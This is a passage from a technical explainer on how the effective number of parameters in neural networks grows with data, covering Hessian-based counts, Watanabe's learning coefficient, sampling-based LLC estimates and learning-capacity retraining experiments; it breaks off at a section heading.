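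Bialek and colleagues demonstrate three kinds of growth with simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. They measured the entropy, or unpredictability, of stretches of N spins. Most of it grows in proportion to N, and this part is pure randomness that is no help in prediction. They subtracted it and examined the remainder, which is the predictive information:

- In a chain where neighboring spins always interact with the same strength, the remainder stayed constant. The last spin contains everything useful for predicting the next one, so a longer stretch teaches nothing more.
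- In a chain where the strength changed at random every 400,000 spins, the remainder grew as log N. A longer stretch gives a better estimate of one unknown number, the current strength.
- In a chain with random interactions at all distances, weaker on average at longer range, the remainder grew as a power of N. Longer stretches keep revealing weaker interactions that shorter ones could not.

The information gained grows logarithmically in an ordinary model with a fixed list of parameters, and the coefficient of the logarithm gives their number. It grows as a power law when there is no such list. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, a shorter paper on the same theory, describes this case as "effectively increasing the number of parameters" as data accumulate. Its example is learning a smooth probability distribution of unknown shape, where the information grows as √N. The spectrum hᵢ = 1/i²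 also gives square-root growth, with I close to (π/2)·√n when τ = 1.

Written language may belong to the power-law class. *Thinking about the brain* says that Claude Shannon's experiments on how well people predict English text, and later analyses of large collections of text, show this behavior. Bialek and colleagues are more cautious and report only hints of it. If written language does belong to this class, a larger body of text always contains further regularities to learn, so there is reason to expect the effective dimension of language models to keep growing. However, this is a property of the text, and it doesn't tell us whether a particular network learns those regularities, or in what order.

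### Counting boxes

A different way to express information as a dimension is to count how many distinguishable models a network can represent. Berezniuk and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Rescale the Fisher information so that its d curvatures, f₁ to f_d, have an average of 1.
2. Measure every direction in units of √(2π/n), which is roughly the smallest difference that n examples can detect. If the parameter ranges from 0 to 1, a direction with curvature f has a length of √(nf/2π) in these units.
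3. Cover the space with boxes of side 1. A direction needs about √(1 + nf/2π) of them, and a perfectly flat direction needs just one. Multiplying over all directions gives the total. If the curvatures depend on the weights, average this product over the whole parameter space.
4. Divide the logarithm of the total by the logarithm of √(n/2π), which is the length of a direction with curvature 1.

If the curvatures are the same everywhere, the result is the sum of log(1 + nf/2π) over all directions, divided by log(n/2π). Apart from the rescaling and the factor of 2π, this is Banerjee's formula for a linear model, with the range of each parameter in place of the prior. It also converges slowly when the curvatures are uneven.

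For the two-parameter model, the box-counting dimension is 1.26 at 100 examples, 1.13 at 10,000 and 1.35 at a million. It falls at first because rescaling raises the larger curvature from about 1 to about 2. The strong direction therefore adds slightly more than one to the dimension, and this excess fades before the weak direction contributes much.

The rescaling also makes the box-counting dimension depend on weights that have no effect on the output. Adding 98 such weights lowers the average curvature, and step 1 compensates by multiplying the two nonzero curvatures by 50. At 10,000 examples, this raises the box-counting dimension from 1.13 to 2.01, although the network can represent exactly the same functions as before. The Hessian effective dimension stays at 1.50. Differences in box-counting dimension between networks of different sizes therefore need careful interpretation.

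In *The power of quantum neural networks*, Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2020) use a slightly modified version of the measure and explain geometrically why a dimension might fall as data grow. They picture the set of models as a thin ribbon coiled into a flat spiral. With few data, the resolution is too coarse to separate neighboring coils, so the spiral looks like a solid two-dimensional disk. With more data, the gaps between the coils become visible but the ribbon's width does not, so the ribbon looks like a one-dimensional line. With still more data, the width also becomes visible, and the dimension returns to 2.

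If the gaps are 0.1 wide, the ribbon is 0.001 wide, and the resolution with n examples is 1/√n, the dimension first changes near 100 examples and changes again near a million. In a space with more dimensions, the dimension of a coiled ribbon that fills a ball could fall from a high value to nearly 1 and then rise to 2.

The disk stage occurs because a single box can cover parts of two neighboring coils. The formula wouldn't detect this, because it uses only the local curvature at each setting of the weights, and the coils are far apart when measured along the ribbon. Abbas and colleagues caution that the geometric interpretation holds only when n is large enough. The spiral is still a useful warning about counts in general, because extra data can show that what looked like several independent kinds of variation was really one, and an accurate count would then go down.

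A higher count can also come from memorizing noise rather than from useful learning. Abbas and colleagues trained a network with 880 weights to classify 1,000 points perfectly, then repeated the training with more and more of the labels replaced at random. The effective dimension of the trained network rose with the share of random labels, even though the number of examples stayed the same.

### Several measures on one spectrum

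The differences between the measures are easiest to see on spectra with known growth laws. The table uses a linear model with τ = 1. The best-fitting weights are at the prior's center in every row except the third.

| Measure | 1/i², n = 10,000 | 1/i², n = 1,000,000 | exp(−0.1i), n = 10,000 | exp(−0.1i), n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian effective dimension | 157 | 1,570 | 92 | 138 |
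| Bayesian model dimensionality | 78 | 785 | 82 | 128 |
| The same, averaged over true weights drawn from the prior | 235 | 2,356 | 102 | 148 |
| Mutual-information dimension, 2I/log n | 33 | 227 | 47 | 70 |

For the 1/i² spectrum at 10,000 examples, the Hessian effective dimension is twice the Bayesian model dimensionality because the first sums g over directions and the second sums g², which gives partly determined directions less weight. Directions beyond the hundredth are less than half determined, and they contribute about 78 to the Hessian effective dimension but only about 14 to the Bayesian model dimensionality. When the true weights are drawn from the prior, partly determined directions count for more than g in the Bayesian model dimensionality, which raises its average to 235. The Bayesian model dimensionality can therefore be 78 or 235 for the same model, prior and amount of data,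 depending on where the best-fitting weights lie.

The mutual-information dimension is lower than the Hessian effective dimension because it counts a direction fully only if the direction's information has grown by ½ log n. At 10,000 examples, 2I is 308, close to twice the Hessian effective dimension. For a power law with exponent a, accumulating the Hessian effective dimension over smaller datasets multiplies it by about a. Dividing 308 by log n, which is 9.2, gives a mutual-information dimension of 33. The hundredth direction is half determined, so it adds 0.5 to the Hessian effective dimension but only 0.69/9.2, or 0.075, to the mutual-information dimension.

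The measures even rank the spectra differently. At 10,000 examples, the Hessian effective dimension is larger for the power law, while the mutual-information dimension is larger for the exponential. Whether one network uses more parameters than another can therefore depend on the measure, even if the prior and the amount of data are the same.

The Hessian effective dimension and both versions of the Bayesian model dimensionality agree more closely in how fast they grow. When the data increase a hundredfold, all three grow about tenfold for the power-law spectrum and rise by 46 for the exponential spectrum. They count partly determined directions differently, which changes the constant in the growth law but not its form.

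The mutual-information dimension grows only 6.8-fold for the power law, because log n increases by half. Someone who fitted a straight line to the two values on logarithmic axes would find an exponent of 0.42 instead of 0.5 and infer that the curvatures fall as i^(−2.4). Multiplying the dimension by log n before fitting removes nearly all of this error.

The growth rates of two measures are therefore safer to compare than their values at one dataset size, provided the prior stays the same and one allows for the factor of log n. The agreement in the table also depends on a quadratic loss with fixed curvatures, and retraining a network can change them.

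## Theory: dimension when the loss surface is degenerate

In an ordinary statistical model, such as a straight-line fit, different parameter settings give different predictions, and the loss curves upward in every direction around a single best setting. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls such a model regular and any other model singular. Neural networks are singular because many weight settings produce the same function.

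The usual calculation still works for some of these duplicates. Swapping two hidden units, for example, gives a separate copy of the best setting with the same curvatures around it. The calculation fails when equivalent settings form a continuous family. If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output, so the loss is flat along those directions. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* explains that the Gaussian approximation to the posterior fails when a curvature is zero, so the result that each parameter adds a penalty of ½ log n no longer holds.

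If the output never depends on a weight, we can drop that weight and count the rest. A weight that affects the loss only beyond second order is harder to handle. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, gives an example that amounts to picking one of two coins at random, tossing it twice and recording the number of heads. The model's two parameters, a and b, set the coins' chances of heads to ½ + b and ½ + a − b. Both coins are in fact fair, so the best setting is a = b = 0.

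Near that setting, the loss exceeds its minimum by about a² + 8b⁴. Changing a shifts the average number of heads. Changing b alone biases the two coins in opposite directions, which leaves the average unchanged and makes zero heads and two heads slightly less common. Those probabilities change in proportion to b², and the loss grows as the square of that change, which gives the b⁴ term.

After 10,000 observations, the data determine a to within about 0.007 and b to within about 0.05. With a hundred times more data, the range for a shrinks tenfold and the range for b only about threefold. As with the w⁴ loss considered earlier, the Hessian effective dimension does not count b.

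### Counting dimensions by volume

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the parameter count with the learning coefficient, λ. As a tolerance t approaches zero, the volume of weights whose loss is within t of the minimum shrinks in proportion to t^λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of log(1/t).

For the loss w², λ is 1/2. For w⁴, the range of acceptable weights is proportional to t^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Making the tolerance t 10,000 times smaller shrinks the acceptable range by a factor of 100 for w² but only 10 for w⁴. In the coin model, a contributes 1/2 and b contributes 1/4, so λ is 3/4 and the effective dimension, 2λ, is 1.5.

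Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the acceptable weights each time a small tolerance is halved. They prove that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged. Unlike the Hessian effective dimension, λ therefore does not depend on how ReLU weights are scaled.

However, two settings that compute the same function can have different coefficients if no such change of coordinates maps the neighborhood of one onto the neighborhood of the other. Lau and colleagues therefore define the local learning coefficient (LLC), which uses only the volume near one setting. Watanabe's original coefficient for the whole model is the smallest LLC among the best settings, because the region with the smallest exponent dominates the volume as the tolerance shrinks.

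The same exponent appears in the free energy, which is minus the log of the total posterior weight of a region before normalization. With L as the lowest loss in the region, Watanabe's formula is:

free energy ≈ n·L + λ·log n

The second term comes from the volume of weights whose loss is within about 1/n of L, which is proportional to n^(−λ). If the volume law includes a logarithm, a slowly varying log log n term also appears. With 10,000 examples, a direction in which the loss grows as w² adds about 4.6 nats to the second term, and one in which it grows as w⁴ adds about 2.3. The formula can be used to find the data size at which a more complex solution overtakes a simpler one.

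The coefficient λ also affects the expected test loss of Bayesian prediction, which Kurumadani gives as the lowest possible loss plus about λ/n, provided the model can represent the true source of the data. A smaller λ means better predictions from the same data, however many parameters the model has. Levine notes that these results are exact only for Bayesian learning.

### A coefficient that changes with resolution

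The learning coefficient λ is defined as a limit as the tolerance goes to zero, so for a fixed model and data source it does not grow with the amount of data, n. However, a measurement made with finite data has finite resolution, so its result can depend on n.

The slope of the complexity cost against log n is a natural quantity to measure. Differentiating the free energy shows that this slope equals n times the posterior average of the excess loss. If the prior is very wide, the slope is exactly 1/2 for the loss w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

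Now take the loss w⁴ + ε²w² with ε = 0.1, which is w⁴ + 0.01w². The two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. That matches the resolution of 10,000 examples. With far fewer examples, the posterior extends well beyond 0.1, where the w⁴ term dominates. With far more, the posterior lies inside that range and the w² term dominates. Numerical integration with a very wide prior gives:

| Examples | Typical size of w | Measured coefficient | Doubled, as a dimension |
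|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The true λ of this loss is 1/2 throughout, because the quadratic term always dominates in the limit. The measured coefficient starts near 1/4, when the curvature is too weak to matter, and approaches 1/2 as the amount of data grows. The Hessian effective dimension with the same wide prior is 1 in every row, because it uses only the curvature at w = 0.

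A measured coefficient can also fall as data increase. The loss w⁴/(w² + 0.0001) behaves like w² far from zero and like w⁴ very close to zero, so its measured coefficient falls from about 0.49 with 100 examples to about 0.25 with 100 million. In general, the derivative of the measured coefficient with respect to log n is the coefficient itself minus n² times the variance of the loss over the posterior, so the coefficient falls wherever the variance term is larger.

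### Bounds from the rank of the Hessian

The rank r of the Hessian is the number of directions with nonzero curvature. At a minimum of the loss in a model with d parameters, the local learning coefficient satisfies:

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4

Each curved direction contributes 1/2. A direction with zero curvature contributes at least 0, which gives the lower bound, an established result. It contributes at most 1/4, because the loss along it rises no faster than a fourth power. The leading term cannot be a third power, because the loss would then fall on one side and the parameter setting would not be a minimum. The upper bound comes from a proof on an internet forum. It agrees with a formula by Kurumadani for a simpler class of models, in which each flat direction counts as 1/m of a parameter, with m at least 2. Both bounds apply to the expected loss over the data source, not to the loss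 on a finite sample, which can curve in directions where the expected loss does not.

*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) points out that the rank also bounds MacKay's count from above, since each fraction in that sum is at most one. Together, the two results imply that the Hessian effective dimension at a minimum is at most 2λ for any amount of data.

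The gap between the bounds grows with the number of flat directions. If a network has 150 million parameters and all but 3 million directions are flat, λ could lie anywhere from 1.5 million to 38 million. In practice, using the bounds also requires deciding which tiny curvatures to treat as zero. The loss w⁴ + 0.01w², for example, has a curvature of 0.02 at its minimum. Counting that as nonzero gives the true λ of 1/2, while treating it as zero gives an upper bound of 1/4, the value measured at coarse resolution.

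Even for a small network, the Hessian's rank can leave λ only loosely bounded. One example has one input, one output and nine hidden units that apply the S-shaped function tanh, and its correct output is always zero. When all 18 weights are zero, the Hessian is also zero, so the rank bounds only place λ between 0 and 4.5. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives a sharper bound from the activation function's Taylor series, its expansion in powers of the input.

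The bound depends on how many of the powers in the series for tanh (1, 3, 5 and so on) can be added in order before their sum exceeds the number of incoming weights, which is nine here. The first three powers add up to 9, so the 18 weights count as at most three parameters and λ is at most 1.5. For networks with one input, this bound matches the known exact values. Higher powers add more to the sum because, when the incoming weights are small, their effects on the output are much weaker and take more data to detect.

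The same network can also produce zero with its outgoing weights at zero and its incoming weights all different in size. Near this setting, the loss is quadratic in the nine outgoing weights, and the incoming weights can vary without changing it, so λ is 4.5. Both settings give the same function, but at 10,000 examples the complexity penalty is about 41 nats near this one and 14 nats near the all-zero setting. With enough data, the posterior therefore concentrates near the all-zero setting.

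### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Exact values are available for only a few kinds of network. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finishes for a polynomial in two variables, which is very far from a language model. For large networks, Lau and colleagues estimate the local coefficient from random samples of nearby weights:

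estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the trained weights)

Here β is the inverse temperature, and nβ takes the place of the number of examples. The samples come from a distribution proportional to exp(−nβ·L(w) − ½γ·|w − w*|²), where L(w) is the loss on the dataset and w* is the trained setting. The localization strength γ acts as a prior precision that holds the samples near w*. In practice, the sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which works like ordinary training with added noise:

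1. Start from the trained weights w*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data, and multiply it by nβ.
3. Take a small step down that gradient, with a pull of strength γ back toward w* and a random kick in every direction. The variance of the kick is tied to the step size.
4. Repeat many times, discarding the early steps, and record the loss after each remaining step.
5. Average those losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

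Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, which Watanabe's theory supports for large n. For a million examples, this makes nβ about 72,000. Later work often uses a much smaller nβ because the sampler then behaves better. Chen and Murfet's *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) reports nβ = 10 and γ = 300 for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. An nβ of 10 gives only the resolution that ten examples would give at β = 1.

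Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units. Such a network computes only a linear function, but its weights are highly redundant, and Miki Aoyagi has derived its exact learning coefficient. The estimates followed the exact values for networks of up to 100 million parameters, even at weights found by ordinary training.

They also applied the estimator to ResNet18, a standard image classifier, where no exact value exists for comparison. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each training step's update into the next) all lowered the estimated LLC and raised test accuracy, while most of the networks reached zero training loss. Every run used the same amount of data, so a difference in LLC between two networks does not by itself imply a difference in the amount of data.

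The agreement for linear networks does not guarantee accuracy elsewhere. *Exact Algebraic Computation* notes that the sampler is not theoretically guaranteed to converge, and that its settings can take a lot of computation to tune when the answer is unknown.

### What the estimate counts in a quadratic basin

When the loss is quadratic around w*, the estimate has a simple formula. In a direction with curvature h, the sampling distribution is a bell curve with precision nβh + γ. The average excess loss is half the curvature times the variance, or ½h/(nβh + γ). Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives:

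estimated LLC = ½ × sum of nβhᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ)

This is half the Hessian effective dimension, with n replaced by nβ and the prior precision τ replaced by γ. The connection extends somewhat beyond exact quadratics. *Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Gibbs-ERM Principle* (2019) proves that an effective dimension of this form controls the expected loss of samples drawn near a minimum, with correction terms for changes in the Hessian.

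With the Pythia-6.9B settings, the fraction for a direction with curvature h is h/(h + 30). This is 0.09 for a curvature of 3, 0.5 for 30, and 0.91 for 300. Raising nβ from 10 to 1,000 without changing γ would lower the curvature at which a direction counts as half determined from 30 to 0.3.

A direction with curvature h far below 30 adds only about h/60 to the estimate, but a large network has very many of them. A million directions with a curvature of 0.03 would add about 500, as much as 1,000 fully determined directions, even though the localization term almost entirely determines the position along each one. A high LLC at these settings could therefore come from a modest number of well-determined directions or a vast number of barely determined ones.

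Localization strength also matters outside quadratic basins. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, studied the loss u²v², whose true λ is 1/2. With nβ = 10,000 and a localization strength of γ = 0.25 pulling toward a point near the minimum, the sampler gave an estimate of about 0.40. With γ = 400, it gave 1.73. Even perfect sampling centered on the minimum would give only 0.43 at γ = 0.25. This shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over a logarithm, so by Cai's formula, reaching 0.49 would take an nβ of roughly 10⁴¹.

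### Patterns too weak to affect the estimate

Chen and Murfet connect the resolution of an LLC estimate to patterns in text. They start from a table of the probability of each continuation after each context. They split this table into modes using singular value decomposition, a standard method for breaking a table into simpler parts. Each mode links a weighted group of contexts to a weighted group of continuations, and its singular value measures its strength.

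Chen and Murfet prove that if a context is always followed by the same continuation, and that continuation follows nothing else, the pair forms its own mode, with a strength equal to the square root of the pair's probability. A pair that makes up 1% of the text has a strength of 0.1, and one that makes up one part in a million has a strength of 0.001.

Modes in real text are less tidy. Chen and Murfet decomposed tables of word fragments from the Pile, a large public text collection, without weighting the contexts by frequency. One strong mode linked "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the continuation "to". Another linked openings such as "(ii" to a closing bracket.

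Ranking the modes by strength and dropping those below a cutoff gives a simplified version of the language. The truncated table can contain negative numbers, so Chen and Murfet use the closest probability distribution that the remaining modes can form. They prove that a network's LLC estimate is nearly the same under this distribution as under the full distribution of text if the dropped modes barely affect the loss or its gradient near the trained weights.

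The proof runs two copies of the sampler from the same starting point with the same random kicks. At each step, the difference between the two gradients pushes the copies apart, while the localization term pulls them back together. The copies therefore stay within a fixed distance of each other, and their losses stay close. With equal step sizes, and ignoring small correction terms, the difference between the two LLC estimates is less than:

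nβ·Q·A/(γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβ·B

In this formula, A bounds the difference between the two gradients and B bounds the difference between the two losses. Q bounds how steep the loss is in the sampled region. M bounds how fast the gradient changes (the Lipschitz condition), so it must be at least as large as the strongest curvature in the region.

Chen and Murfet suggest Q = 10 for large language models, based on gradient sizes seen in training. If M were 20, the Pythia-6.9B settings would give a bound of 10A + 20B. Keeping the bound to 1 would require, for example, A = 0.05 and B = 0.025.

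A larger β amplifies any difference between the two losses, so A and B must shrink to keep the same guarantee, which requires keeping weaker modes in the simplified distribution. In this sense, β helps set the threshold below which modes have no noticeable effect on the estimate. The theorem does not show that modes above the threshold do affect it.

### Testing the theorem's assumptions

The Lipschitz condition is the most restrictive assumption. The theorem requires M to be less than γ/(nβ), which is 30 for the Pythia-6.9B settings. Chen and Murfet found no curvature estimates for large transformers, so they cite a small image classifier with 270,000 parameters whose largest curvature was about 150. They suggest halving nβ and doubling γ, which raises the limit to 120, still below 150.

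In the quadratic formula, 30 is also the curvature at which a direction counts as half determined. Both thresholds equal γ/(nβ), so they match for any settings. The theorem therefore applies only when every direction in the sampled region counts as less than half determined. If M is 20 and γ stays at 300, raising nβ to 15 violates this condition. Raising γ in proportion to nβ avoids the violation but leaves every fraction in the quadratic formula unchanged, so the estimate gets no better at resolving weaker curvatures.

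The condition is probably stricter than necessary. It limits positive and negative curvature equally, but if the steps are small enough, positive curvature pulls the two copies of the sampler together and only strong negative curvature pushes them apart. A refined proof might therefore allow large positive curvatures while excluding curvatures below −30. That exclusion could matter, since *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* found very large negative curvatures in a 120-billion-parameter model.

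How small A and B are in practice is also unknown. Chen and Murfet argue that a network with no capacity left for rare word pairs has little gradient toward learning them, and that networks struggle to learn fine distinctions before coarse ones. These arguments make a small A plausible for the weakest modes, but Chen and Murfet do not measure A or B in a trained network. Their argument for a small B also uses a simplified case in which every dropped mode is a single pair of sequences that occur only together.

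The proof also requires batches large enough for their gradients to stay close to the true gradient, whereas the sampler's main advantage is that it works with small batches. Chen and Murfet acknowledge this weakness and expect the batch noise to average out over many steps, but the proof does not cover that case.

### Networks that are not at a minimum

The definition of the LLC requires a local minimum of the expected loss, which large language models probably never reach. Training ends while the loss is still falling, so the sampler can find weights with a lower loss than the starting point. The estimator's subtraction can then give a negative number, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient.

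The error grows with the resolution, nβ. Suppose the loss is quadratic, the loss at the trained weights is 0.001 above its local minimum, and the localization is weak enough for the sampler to reach that minimum. The estimate is then too low by 0.001 times nβ, which is 0.01 at nβ = 10 and 100 at nβ = 100,000. Low values of nβ may therefore seem to work partly because they make this error small.

Cai measured the effect in five small networks during training on handwritten digits, with nβ = 10,000. After the first pass through the data, the average LLC estimate was −3,161, because the sampled losses were about 0.32 lower than the networks' own average loss of 0.79. The estimate became positive at the ninth pass and reached 373 by the hundredth. Most of the early rise reflects the networks' approach to a minimum rather than growth in the number of parameters they use.

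Chen and Murfet offer a possible explanation for the stable estimates obtained from language models. Hoogland and colleagues had earlier suggested that the estimator might effectively measure a different loss surface, one on which the trained weights are at a stationary point. Chen and Murfet propose that this surface might be the loss on the simplified distribution. A network might have finished learning the strong modes while the weak ones are still changing its weights. An estimate insensitive to the weak modes would then describe a surface on which the network is near a minimum.

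The theorem supports only part of this explanation. It shows that the two estimates are close under its assumptions, but not that the trained weights minimize the simplified loss. Chen and Murfet say they have not fully resolved the problem.

The explanation is testable because, if the gradient of the simplified loss is zero at the trained weights, the gradient of the full loss there must be smaller than A. In the example with M = 20, keeping the bound to 1 requires A to be below 0.1 even if B is zero. If the full gradient is larger than 0.1, either the network is not at a minimum of the simplified loss or the theorem cannot guarantee that accuracy. The test requires a gradient averaged over a large amount of text, since the gradient of a single small batch is mostly noise.

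Cai builds on a different estimator, which Toru Imai proposed in 2019. It multiplies the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)², so it doesn't require subtracting the loss at the trained weights. The result is half the Bayesian model dimensionality, calculated at inverse temperature β. This estimate cannot be negative, but a slope still distorts it. On a slope with constant gradient g, the usual estimate is −(nβ)²·|g|²/γ and the variance estimate is (nβ)²·|g|²/γ.

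Random variation between batches also inflates the variance. Cai estimated this noise by evaluating the same weights on many batches, and found that it made up 77.5% of the raw variance at the fortieth pass through the digits. Between the fortieth and hundredth passes, the average raw estimate fell from 801 to 559, while the average estimate corrected for this noise rose from 180 to 228. The corrected estimate rose in all five networks, but the rise disappeared when Cai removed the part of the loss variation that a straight slope would produce.

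## Experiments that retrain networks on more data

Training a separate network at each dataset size is the most direct way to see how the effective dimension grows with data, but it takes a lot of compute, particularly if each one also requires a Hessian or posterior samples. The learning capacity requires only the test loss, the average loss on examples kept out of training.

### Learning capacity

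*On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) defined the learning capacity by treating the number of examples as analogous to inverse temperature. A small dataset leaves many settings of the weights plausible, just as a hot gas spreads over many states. Adding data narrows the range of plausible weights, as cooling the gas narrows its range of states.

The heat capacity of a gas is the rate at which its average energy rises with temperature. Replacing average energy with test loss and temperature with 1/n gives the learning capacity:

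C = n² × (fall in test loss per added example)

The factor n² appears because adding one example lowers 1/n by about 1/n².

With ample data, the expected test loss of Bayesian prediction is about λ/n above the lowest possible loss. One more example lowers this loss by about λ/n², so C approaches the learning coefficient λ, which is d/2 in an ordinary model with d parameters. LaMont and Wiggins point out that this matches the equipartition theorem in physics, where each degree of freedom adds one half to the heat capacity.

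With less data, the prior also matters. For a quadratic loss with its minimum at the prior's center, Chen and colleagues derive

C = ½ × sum of (nhᵢ/(nhᵢ + τ))²

The capacity is half the Bayesian model dimensionality for the same case, so a half-determined direction adds only 1/8 to it. The two-parameter model with curvatures of 1 and 0.0001 has a capacity of 0.49 at 100 examples, 0.625 at 10,000 and 0.99 at a million.

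The capacity describes how much a model is still learning at a given n, which can differ from how much the data have already determined. LaMont and Wiggins give the example of estimating an average that must be a whole number, from measurements whose noise has variance 15. With fewer than about 15 measurements, the error bar is wider than the gap between whole numbers, and the parameter adds the usual ½ to the capacity. With far more than 15, only one whole number fits the data. More measurements then don't improve the estimate, so the capacity falls to zero even though the data determine the parameter completely.

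Degenerate settings also lower the capacity. LaMont and Wiggins simulated a mixture of two substances that decay at different rates, which has three free parameters. With 100 observations, the capacity was 1.5 when the substances were equally common and 0.61 when one was absent, because the absent substance's decay rate has no effect on the data.

### One hundred networks for each dataset size

In 2023, Chen and colleagues turned this definition into a large retraining experiment. For each dataset size n, they followed these steps:

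1. Draw four datasets of n examples at random.
2. Split each dataset into five parts. Train on four parts and test on the fifth, giving each part a turn as the test set.
3. Repeat every training from five random starts, which makes 100 networks in all.
4. Average the test losses.

They did this at 14 sizes between 200 and 50,000 for the image classifiers. Small errors in the test loss become large errors in its slope, so they fitted a smooth curve to the losses and differentiated it. The study, including its variations, used about 35,000 networks.

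The image tasks were telling odd from even handwritten digits (MNIST) and sorting small color photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10). The language task was predicting words in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. At the largest dataset sizes, the results were:

| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 hidden units | MNIST | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.09 |
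| LeNet | MNIST | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.04 |
| AllCNN | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 0.53 |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 0.43 |
| RNN | WikiText-2 | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 5.53 |
| LSTM | WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 4.86 |

AllCNN and Wide-ResNet are convolutional image classifiers, and the RNN and LSTM are recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. Each network's capacity is less than 2% of its number of weights, so its effective dimension, which is twice the capacity, is less than 4%.

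If the capacity C stays constant, doubling the data from n to 2n lowers the test loss by C/(2n). The drop is about 0.06 for the Wide-ResNet at 50,000 images and about 0.002 for LeNet.

The same check suggests that the language models' capacities may have been calculated from the number of rows of text, not words. Chen and colleagues report those capacities at n = 2 million, presumably words, which would mean that doubling the text lowers the LSTM's loss by only 0.004. However, they list dataset sizes of up to 40,000 rows. With n = 40,000, the drop would be 0.18, which is much more believable for a network trained on so little text. If they did count rows, the capacities calculated from words would be about 50 times larger, or roughly 740,000 for the LSTM, which is 5% of its weights.

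The error bars are too wide to rank the two MNIST networks. LeNet's capacity could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 430, and the fully connected network's range covers nearly all of the same interval. The CIFAR-10 ranges also overlap.

Chen and colleagues propose that, at a given dataset size, the network with the smaller capacity has the lower test loss. They tested this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and averages 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over dataset sizes, the correlation between capacity and test loss was 0.40 on MNIST, 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and −0.03 on WikiText-2. They describe the image results as good correlations, but 0.22 is weak. Their table also includes two exceptions to the proposal. The Wide-ResNet has a larger estimated capacity but a lower test loss than AllCNN, and the LSTM has a larger estimated capacity but a lower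 test loss than the RNN.

### How much of the curve comes from the fit

In these experiments, the capacity rises with the amount of data, except at the smallest and largest amounts, where it is flat. However, the fitting methods would produce some of this pattern regardless of the networks' actual capacity.

Chen and colleagues used two kinds of curve. One was a seventh-order polynomial, constrained so that the capacity could only increase with n. The other was a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

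C(n) = a·n^c/(n^c + B)

where a, B and c are fitted constants. With c positive, this curve also rises everywhere, and it must level off at a. Neither method could have found a capacity that falls as data are added, so the fitted curves alone can't show that capacity always grows.

With c = 1, the sigmoid has the same form as MacKay's fraction n·h/(n·h + τ), multiplied by a, so it describes how the Hessian effective dimension grows when many directions share the same curvature. A power-law spectrum, like those measured in LeNet and in language models, would spread the growth over a much wider range of dataset sizes.

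The flat region at large n is only partly built into the fit, which can place it beyond the measured range, as it did for AllCNN and the LSTM, whose capacities were still rising at the largest sizes. A test with random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, is more convincing. The capacity kept rising when the trees could grow without limit, but it leveled off when Chen and colleagues restricted each of the 1,000 trees to 100 end points, as expected of a model with limited flexibility.

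If a capacity has leveled off, more data can lower the test loss by at most C/n. For the Wide-ResNet, this is 0.12, so unlimited data of the same kind would lower its test loss only from 0.43 to about 0.31. Training the same network on several times as many photographs would test this prediction. If the loss kept falling below 0.31, the flat region would be an artifact of the fit. A test loss that falls more slowly than 1/n corresponds to a capacity that keeps growing.

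The similarity between architectures at small n also has an arithmetical explanation. The capacity is n times the rate at which loss falls per unit of log n. At n = 200, even a rapid fall of 0.5 per unit gives a capacity of only 100, which looks like zero on a graph that reaches 5,000.

The sampling procedure may have inflated the capacity values at large n. Chen and colleagues say they drew the datasets with replacement, so the same image can appear more than once. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so when n is 50,000, a held-out image has about a 55% chance of also appearing among the images used for training, compared with 8% when n is 5,000. If the experiment worked exactly as described, this overlap would make the test loss fall too fast as n grows, which would make the capacity too high.

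Chen and colleagues also estimated the capacity with a method that doesn't force the estimates to rise. They trained with added noise, gradually enlarged the dataset during the run, and took differences in the test loss directly. The results were noisy and much higher than the main estimates, but they showed the same broad rise, and the CIFAR-10 values did not level off. But the networks that had seen more data had also trained for longer, so this method doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

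In 2020, Maddox and colleagues found evidence that the effective number of parameters grows with data, without fitting a test-loss curve. As they gave a small Bayesian network more data, the effective dimension of its Hessian rose, and its posterior samples stayed widely spread in fewer directions. A linear regression with 200 features behaved the same way, and the effective dimension of its Hessian approached a limit.

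The Hessian's dimension rises partly just because the loss is summed over more examples, so the narrowing of the samples is better evidence. However, that narrowing was found using Bayesian sampling in a very small network rather than ordinary training of a large one.

### A second count on the same networks

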